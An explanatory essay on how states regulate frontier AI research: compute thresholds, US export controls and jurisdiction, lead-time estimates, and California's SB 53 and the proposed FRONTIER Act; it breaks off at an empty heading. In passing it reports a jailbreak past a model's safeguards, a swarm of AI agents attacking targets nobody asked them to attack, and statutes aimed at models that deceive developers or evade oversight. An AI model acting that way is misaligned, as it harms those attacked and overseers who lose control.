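# The state as regulator of frontier AI research: domestic law, export controls and international influence

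## What it means for a state to regulate AI research

Frontier AI research is the work of building the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Few organisations can afford it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Most frontier companies operate under US or Chinese law.

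Governments have begun to regulate AI research through statutes, executive orders and export controls. Export controls forbid sending a good or technology to certain places, people or uses without a government licence. If a line of AI research turned out to be dangerous, who could stop it, and with what legal power? The answer depends largely on how early in a model's life the state intervenes and on what it can control, such as a company, a shipment of chips, a computer file or a person.

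### Compute, weights and training runs

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and other data, usually for weeks or months, and adjust the weights at each step to improve the model's outputs. The finished weights are stored as a file. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive from an electronics shop.

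AI researchers call computing power "compute". They measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. According to Belfield, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and its GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many.

Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, which engineers call inference. This difference shapes most proposals for control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared the ingredients of AI in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and found chips the easiest to govern, because they are physical and countable and come from very few manufacturers. Data, algorithms and weights are much harder to control, since anyone who has them can copy them. A state therefore has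 the most control before a model exists. Afterwards, in Barnett's view, a government might delete every copy and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so.

### From research to release

Research, in the narrow sense, is the search for new methods, such as a better network design or a cheaper way to train. It does not always need much hardware. Sastry and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design beneath today's language models, came out of work that used about as much data and compute as researchers already had. Development is building a particular model, from choosing the design and data through the training run to fine-tuning. The next stage is internal use, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. Release means giving outsiders access to the model,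 either through the developer's servers or by publishing the weights.

Regulators of aircraft and medicines rely on a sequence of this kind, and some writers would apply one to AI. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring government approval before training, before publication of the weights, and before customers get access through the developer's servers. The paper also concedes that danger comes from research as well as from development, but none of these approvals would be required before research begins.

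The boundaries between the stages are also unclear. A developer can predict that a larger training run will produce a better model, but, as Belfield notes, often learns what the model can do only after training or even after release. The training run is then an experiment that produces the very model the state was worried about, so a government that waits for the results acts too late. To act earlier, it needs a proxy for danger, which is why several statutes use the amount of training compute. Belfield imagines that regulators will eventually require approval before each frontier training run, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

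Internal use also blurs the line between research and deployment. When a model helps to build its successor, the company can classify the work as R&D even though it relies on the model every day. Kwon and Casper traced how lawmakers handle this. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but it can also be read to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier developers, adds duties for companies that use a model "extensively" in-house but doesn't define the word. A federal bill from the same year would forbid non-compliant deployment, but only once a model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper argue that, under that bill, a company could run a highly capable internal system for years in breach of its duties without anyone outside noticing.

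States regulate most products at release, but Sastry and colleagues think that regulating only release would not be enough for the most severe AI risks. Thieves can steal weights that a company never published and run them on modest hardware. If someone uses a model to design a pathogen, the design can spread by email without the model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore separates the power to restrict training from the power to restrict post-training (the later fine-tuning) and inference. Limits on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists.

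A ban on AI research itself would have to specify which ideas it covers. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists the research it would restrict, including training methods that greatly raise general capability or cut the compute it requires, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and the design of better AI chips. An international body would classify each activity as "controlled" or "prohibited".

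The case for regulating research itself is that better algorithms could undermine limits on training compute. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 10²⁵ in two years at the slow rate and about 3 × 10²² at the fast rate, so a fixed limit might still work or might be nearly useless by then. For enforcement, Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This is much more intrusive than counting chips, and it fails if the researchers move to a country that will not cooperate.

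### What people mean by dangerous

The most concrete worry is that a model will help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a US company warned officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on an Anthropic model. The method reportedly gave access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

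A separate concern is loss of control, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and evades their attempts to supervise it. Kwon and Casper report that California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

Companies advertise their use of AI to speed up AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and that its model Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers increasingly use highly capable models in this way, with limited outside oversight. Barnett counts such a system as catastrophically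 dangerous even if it could hurt nobody itself, because it might produce a successor that could. It would also find better algorithms simply by running, with no large training run for an inspector to spot.

People disagree about how large these dangers are. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats human extinction as a real risk and wants governments to be able to halt development, even if they see no reason to do so yet. Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, wrote when GPT-4 was new that military use was the more immediate concern, and that existing weapons-related export rules already covered a fair part of it. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Anthropic said that the flaw at issue in the June 2026 episode was narrow, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially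 halt new releases. But the company told the Associated Press that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process, so part of the disagreement is about who decides and on what evidence.

### What a state can get hold of

Companies are the obvious target, since they have addresses and officers and can pay fines. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. This is a modest demand, since Kwon and Casper note that regulators don't get the underlying test data and have no independent way to check the summary.

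A state can regulate chips by controlling their shipment. In October 2022 the US government tightened its controls on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Data centres do not move, so governments have asked for information about them instead. An executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report the location and total computing power of any very large cluster. The precedent for controlling models themselves is recent. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, and it lifted the order on June 30.

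US export controls cover knowledge that people carry in their heads. Under the "deemed export" rule, if an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same room, the conversation counts as an export.

GovAI's *AI Policy Levers* ranks ten US powers by how likely the government is to use them on AI for explicit national security purposes. Federal research spending comes first and restrictions on foreign investment second. Secrecy orders, which can stop an inventor from disclosing the contents of a patent application, are in the lower half. The "born secret" doctrine comes last. US law applies it to nuclear weapons, so that certain information is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. The ranking is a judgement, but it fits a general pattern in which American governments find it easier to withhold money than to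 forbid speech.

### How a licence works

People may ordinarily do whatever the law does not forbid. A licensing rule reverses that default by prohibiting an activity until an official permits a particular applicant to do it, often with conditions. The official need not show that harm has occurred, and the applicant must wait while the application is pending.

The main US example for AI consists of a statute, a set of regulations and the agency that enforces them. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), Congress gave the president broad authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The act has no expiry date (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). Its 1979 predecessor lapsed in 2001, and presidents then kept the system running by declaring a national emergency. The Bureau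 of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules under the act, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In July 2025, BIS's *Part 730*, the introduction to the regulations, still named the 1979 act as their main basis, while BIS's *Is your export activity subject to the EAR?* correctly named the 2018 act.

An exporter first checks whether the EAR cover the item. If they do, the exporter looks it up on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code that shows which destinations require a licence. The exporter must then check the buyer against lists of restricted parties and consider how the buyer intends to use the item. An unlisted product can still need a licence if the exporter knows it will go into a missile or a biological weapon. BIS can also require a licence for a particular transaction by notifying the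 company directly. According to BIS, only a relatively small percentage of the exports it covers require a licence application.

Export controls leave a large gap in the regulation of AI research. CSET explains that export law does not cover activities that take place entirely within the United States and involve no foreign persons. If an American company with only American staff starts a risky training run in Texas and shares the results with no foreigner, BIS has no export to license, and the government would need another law to stop the run.

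### Three grounds for authority

Territory is the simplest basis for a state's claim to regulate. A state may regulate what happens inside its borders, whoever does it, so a foreign company's data centre in Virginia falls under American law just as an American company's does.

A state can regulate its own people and companies abroad on the basis of nationality. The EAR forbid "U.S. persons", wherever they are, to support the making of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In October 2022 BIS used the same part of the rules to restrict support for advanced chip production in China. An American engineer at a Chinese chip plant could therefore need a licence to keep working there, even if nothing in the building came from the United States.

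The last and most contentious ground is control of an input that others need. A mild version covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, typically 10 or 25 per cent. The foreign direct product rule goes further and covers certain goods made with specified American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain nothing American. It can govern a sale between two foreign firms of a product that never enters the United States. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) traces the rule to 1959 and describes its rapid growth after 2020, when BIS used it against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

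It is debatable whether international law allows a state to regulate conduct abroad because it controls an input. A state needs a "genuine connection" to whatever it regulates, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six traditional kinds, which include territory and nationality but not control of an input. Defenders of such regulation therefore have to base it on one of the listed connections. Voetelink chooses the protective principle, which allows a state to act against foreign conduct that threatens its security, with espionage and counterfeiting as the classic cases. He thinks the argument works in principle but wants the US government to justify its decisions better.

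These claims overlap, and customary international law has no rule for ranking them. A French researcher in San Francisco is subject to American law by territory and can also be subject to French law by nationality. But a state can have the right to make a rule without the power to enforce it, because its police generally may not act outside its borders. A government that cannot arrest a foreign manufacturer may still be able to enforce its rules by cutting off the machines, software and spare parts the factory depends on. It can do this only if it supplies something that other states cannot easily replace.

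## Why regulation centres on states with their own AI developers

Most of what other states cannot easily replace in frontier AI is American, including the leading developers and the cloud companies that rent them computers. A few firms in a few places do nearly all the frontier work, and the governments of those places can force them to stop. Companies can only make promises, international bodies have no means of enforcement, and a government with no developers on its territory has no one to stop. This suggests that if regulation works anywhere, it should work in the host state, meaning the state where the developers are.

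The argument is mostly right about where the power lies. It is weaker on how much that power can achieve.

### How few firms and places

*Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to work out where AI chips go. Of the AI compute added since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. A chart in *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG that draws on Epoch and Federal Reserve data, puts the European Union below 5%.

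The figures for China are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own as lower bounds because little information about Chinese data centres is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equivalent in computing power to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip used as a common unit). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so even counting smuggled chips, China's share would be only about 12%.

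Ownership of AI compute is as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some frontier developers belong to these companies, and others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent from them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the most, at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and SpaceXAI the least, at 0.6 million. Including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, the total for the five was about 6.1 million, a little over a third of Stanford's world total. A rule that covered only those five would leave most of the hardware available to others.

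Counts of models show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 of the notable models of 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5, while France, Britain, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. Companies made 87 of the 95 models on the list and universities made one. The list is hand-picked and counts a model once for every country where its authors work. But Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all models when models are weighted by training compute.

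AI research is spread more widely around the world than computing power. China leads the world in AI publications, citations and patents, according to Stanford HAI, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. A US law against publishing certain methods would therefore cover much less of the world's research than one would expect from the compute figures.

The hardware supply chain is narrower still. Belfield compares it with the trade in nuclear dual-use goods, where a club of exporting states, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, sets the rules. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Belfield's comparison assumes that better models will keep needing far more compute. If they don't, or if developers learn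 to spread a training run over many small sites, a narrow supply chain gives governments much less control.

### Who can give the order

Developers say they cannot set the pace alone. In June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier work. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments must decide the rules. In September Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the others. Under his proposal, companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to bring in authoritarian states. Amodei concedes that some coordination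 between companies is legally difficult and needs government support.

International bodies depend on states to enforce their rules. An international inspector, for example, could enter a data centre in Texas only with the US government's consent. Koonin (2026), a former US energy official at Stanford's Hoover Institution, observes in the working paper *Regulating AI Development* that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular countries.

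A state that hosts AI developers has a stronger means of control than fines. Belfield suggests that governments let a company amass a very large stock of advanced chips only if it submits to oversight. Koonin doubts that this control would last. Banks accept supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its models.

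Moving abroad would be hard for OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that the company's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI owns very little of that hardware. It would have to find another country with as much spare capacity, and the United States could block chip exports there. Publishing its model weights is a more credible threat, since it takes minutes and nobody can undo it. But the company would give away its main product, and it would still need a data centre to train the next one.

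### What a state without developers can do

A state without its own AI developers can still regulate inputs. Taiwan was not listed among the countries with notable models in 2025, yet almost every developer depends on a chip factory there. Countries that host data centres also have some influence, because Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in Southeast Asia, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports. A large market such as the European Union can set conditions on what foreign developers sell there. But none of these governments can order a developer in California to stop a training run.

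### The arithmetic of acting alone

A rough model shows why the size of the host matters. It is only an illustration:

global reduction = share of world activity × cut at home × (1 − leakage)

Leakage is the share of the restricted activity that reappears in another country. Suppose a state hosts 70% of the world's frontier AI research and passes a law that halves it, and 30% of the lost work reappears abroad. The world total falls by 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 24.5%. If a state with 5% of the research passed the same law, with the same leakage, the world total would fall by less than 2%.

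| Who acts | Share | Cut at home | Leakage | Global reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant host | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 24.5% |
| Dominant host, heavy leakage | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% |
| Small host | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.75% |
| Two largest hosts together | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% |

The leakage figures are guesses, and the closest thing to evidence for them is what happened when states restricted research in other fields. Leakage probably varies with the type of rule, since a ban gives founders and investors a strong reason to leave and a reporting duty gives nobody much reason to. Leakage should also fall when the main host states act together, because the work then has fewer places to go, an assumption used in the last row of the table.

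A bigger problem is that the model measures the total amount of activity, and danger may not be proportional to that total. Suppose ten developers are building a risky kind of AI system. Nine are careful and each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, while the tenth is reckless and has a 20% chance. If the chances are independent, the overall risk is 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.8), or about 27%. A state that governs the nine careful developers and eliminates their risk lowers the total only to 20%, whereas a state that governs just the reckless one and makes it as careful as the rest lowers it to below 10%. Leakage could even increase the risk if work moves from a careful country to a lax one.

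In the extreme case, a certain model would cause a catastrophe no matter who built it. Cutting the world's frontier AI research by a quarter would then change only who builds the model first, and when. The host state can delay the catastrophe but not prevent it, so the quantity to estimate is the length of the delay in months.

### How many months a halt would buy

The nearest competitors are months behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The gap is also larger on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of eight to ten months on private ones and four to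 six months on public ones.

All these figures compare released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to an average Chinese lag of seven, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

If American developers stopped tomorrow and everyone else continued at the same speed, the others would catch up in roughly four to nine months and then take the lead. This is the standard objection to acting alone. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

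But the followers might not carry on at the same speed, because part of their speed comes from the leader. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. They also read about methods that have already worked, and can buy older training data cheaply. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another.

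ChinaTalk takes its estimate of the effect from the think tank IFP. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves roughly the observed gap. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

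The evidence on distillation is thin, and the compute ratio is disputed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. This lower ratio reduces the estimated lead only modestly. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the step before, so the lead should grow with the logarithm of the ratio. If a sixteenfold advantage gives a lead of 13 months, a ninefold one gives about 10. Sixteen is four doublings, so a rule that halved American compute would shorten the lead by about three months.

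These numbers give a rough range for how long followers would take to catch up after a unilateral halt. If they keep everything they have borrowed and continue at their usual speed, they would reach the halted frontier in about seven months. If their own research first has to catch up with what they borrowed, it would take 13 or 14 months. The lower end is shorter still if the four months that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models is the better guide to the present gap. A slowdown would use up the same lead more gradually. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as saying that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on safety, which is more than the present lead would safely allow.

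If American companies delayed every new release by another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh outputs to learn from, and according to ChinaTalk the gap might hardly change. But the American companies' internal models would keep improving, so the delay would not reduce the dangers of internal use.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, therefore separate the capability that China produces itself from the part it gets from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They single out distillation because it may be both influential and fixable. American companies are already trying. Anthropic told of early evidence that its new defences had cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Hiding a model's reasoning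 also does little for coding, where the customer can see each action that the model takes.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. The estimates above partly support this objection. China's total of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 was slightly more than OpenAI's alone, so a single national project could have matched the largest American developer, but only by shutting down most other AI in the country.

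Even a few months' lead can be useful if someone acts on it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the gap in cyber capability as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities spread without safeguards.

### A regulator that is also in the race

A host state has its own reasons not to slow its companies down. Koonin lists intelligence, cyber operations and military logistics among the advantages of leading in AI. By his account, Trump withdrew an ambitious draft order on overseeing frontier models, saying he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership. The scaled-back order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing and ruled out mandatory licences.

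The conflict became public in September. Amodei's essay of September 12 gave two reasons for slowing down: since the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident that involved the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with his call to slow down.

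Trump rejected it on September 14, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*). Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* quotes other posts in which he said that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that whoever wins AI wins. Trump did not deny that the government could stop a developer, but he kept that decision for himself and wanted to protect the American lead.

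The developers have a conflict of interest too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown can benefit the company in the lead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but does not want the companies to set the pace. Trump was suspicious for a different reason, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

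Trump and Amodei agree on keeping ahead of China, but even that aim has not produced a steady policy. NDTV reports that Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling Nvidia's H200 to China, and has held back from sanctioning companies that distil American models. One reason for caution is that China could restrict exports of the rare earths that American weapons need.

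Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. People in Washington told Qian that tighter export controls would make them more comfortable with a slower pace, but none could say clearly how large a lead would be enough. In China, the proposal looked like another attempt to compete. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

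### Koonin's case against regulating development

Koonin does not object to rules on how people use AI, in hiring or medicine for instance, but he thinks that regulating the development of more capable systems is mostly hopeless. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants that satellites can see, and makers of biological weapons may have to order DNA that suppliers can screen. A data centre that trains a language model looks from outside like one that forecasts the weather, and Koonin says that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to begin development. He expects states to break any agreement that reduces their military power. He also thinks that doctors, farmers and software developers will want the benefits too much for any government to resist for long.

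Koonin's account of verification fits small projects better than frontier ones. His example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion weights on a rented cluster. According to Stanford HAI, the largest models whose size developers report have had close to a trillion weights for three years, and a site that draws as much power as a city is difficult to hide. Epoch AI, for example, estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Such estimates don't show what the chips are computing, so an inspector would still have to go inside.

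Koonin also writes that a bedroom can now be a laboratory, and this is becoming more accurate with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match a frontier model's performance within a year. A host state can therefore delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability much better than it can prevent its spread.

Koonin calls regulation that slows the West without equally slowing others "strategic abdication". The estimates of drafting weaken this objection, because followers who depend on American models would also slow somewhat. His point about benefits is harder to answer. Amodei, who wants the slowdown, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Slowing frontier research would leave existing models in use, but some patients would wait longer for treatments that only better models could find.

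Koonin's own programme also relies on the host state. He would require developers in the United States to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body, which could confidentially demand fixes. He would not give that body the power to approve or refuse a release, so it could not stop a model even if its examiners found a danger that no fix could remove.

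## How legislation reaches AI developers before a model is released

California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws close to Koonin's programme, in which developers disclose their risks but do not need approval for their models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has passed no equivalent, but its members have proposed much stronger powers, including orders to stop a training run.

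### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun a training run that it intends to take past that figure. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time of its release.

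The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to stop a model.

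SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft, notes that the state definitions require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury, although they also count some cases in which a model deceives its developer. In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not a reportable incident until someone is hurt, and the stolen copy may have spread widely by then.

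New York's RAISE Act follows the California model and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Tam's *United States*, a guide for companies, reports that Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. It also describes a narrower Connecticut law on whistleblowers and internal risk reporting.

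An Illinois auditor checks whether a company complied with the law, which mostly means whether it kept the commitments in its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well outside the state, which is plausible given how closely New York copied the law.

### From planning to release

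The table shows how the state laws and the main federal proposals apply at each stage of a model's life. The FRONTIER Act column describes the bill as introduced in July 2026.

| Stage | State laws | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Other federal bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Large developers publish a safety framework | Large developers also register and pay a fee | Regulator may limit growth in capabilities or inputs | Sanders–Casar: no superintelligence at all |
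| Training | No separate approval | Commerce Secretary may suspend it in an emergency | The same limits apply | Sanders–Casar ban |
| Internal use | California: confidential risk summary every quarter | Quarterly summary, outside assessments, emergency orders | Government evaluators test the model first | Kill Switch Act leaves out models that only the developer uses |
| Release | Public report on the model | Public report, emergency orders | Government tests; Secretary may block release | MONITOR: approval first. Kill Switch: shutdown after an incident |

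### Who could stop a training run

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill sorts developers into tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" one, those thresholds are $5 billion earned and $10 billion spent.

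The bill would require a large developer to file a statement with the Commerce Department before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. The statement would name the company's owners, offices and contact people, and a company that failed to file would pay $10,000 a day. The bill gives the department no grounds for refusing a complete and truthful filing, so it would create a registration system rather than a licensing system.

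The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, internal use or deployment of a frontier model, so the power covers training as well as release. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The casualty and damage figures match California's. The harm must also arise from the model helping with a weapon in a way that public sources could not, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

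This test is looser than it first appears, because a catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass harm. Read literally, the test requires only that the risk be present, and the harm could be years away. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning.

The Secretary first issues a provisional order, then a final one. The provisional order rests on a preliminary determination, and the Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then hold the hearing and decide within 30 days, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, and the company may then carry on unless the Secretary has issued a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary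 can renew it on new findings.

No judge could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The company could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The company could appeal that court's decision. The order would stay in force during the case unless the district court suspended it. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence, which is a lot for a developer whose lead over its rivals is a few months.

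Violating an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if the violation was wilful. An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. It would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not apply to a foreign company that had distilled the model on its own.

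Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington for an order, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would better protect companies against hasty or political orders, but the government would have to persuade a judge of a new technical danger while the model was still running.

Both bills would rule out other means of regulation. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency order the only way any official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic for roughly that purpose in June. Had the bill been law, Anthropic could have challenged that action in court, although the government might have replied that it was acting for a reason other than imminent catastrophic risk.

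The bill also leaves unclear whether the Secretary can suspend an unfinished training run. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company whose run has reached 4 × 10²⁵ could argue that it has no frontier model yet and that the Secretary has nothing to suspend. The definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite reading, because it includes a company that has only "initiated" training. California avoids this ambiguity by counting the compute that a developer intends to use.

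### Does the FRONTIER Act set a safety standard?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act as having no binding federal safety standards, while the bill's supporters speak of clear, uniform safety standards. The July text could give readers either impression.

Some of the bill's rules are plainly binding. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, and a large developer that broke its framework could face penalties of $1 million a day. But in the framework, the developer reports its own risk thresholds. An ambitious Under Secretary might try to write limits on risk into the minimum requirements, and developers would probably sue.

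The bill contains what looks like a safety standard. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside assessor to report at least every six months on whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessments would cover internal use. If the assessor found a shortfall, it would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to explain what it will do.

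The July bill makes companies follow set procedures but places no binding limit on risk. A company must respond to its assessor's advice, but unless the danger is imminent, it could publish an unfavorable assessment, reject the advice and continue training. It can be penalized for refusing access, failing to hire an assessor or failing to file its response, but not for failing to meet the acceptable level of risk. If the danger is imminent, the assessor must alert the Secretary within 72 hours, and the emergency power applies.

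Trahan's revision extends the bill further into research. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that it would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Hashim and colleagues' description suggests that the revised bill still lets developers and their assessors decide how much risk is acceptable.

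### Tests, licences, switches and a ban

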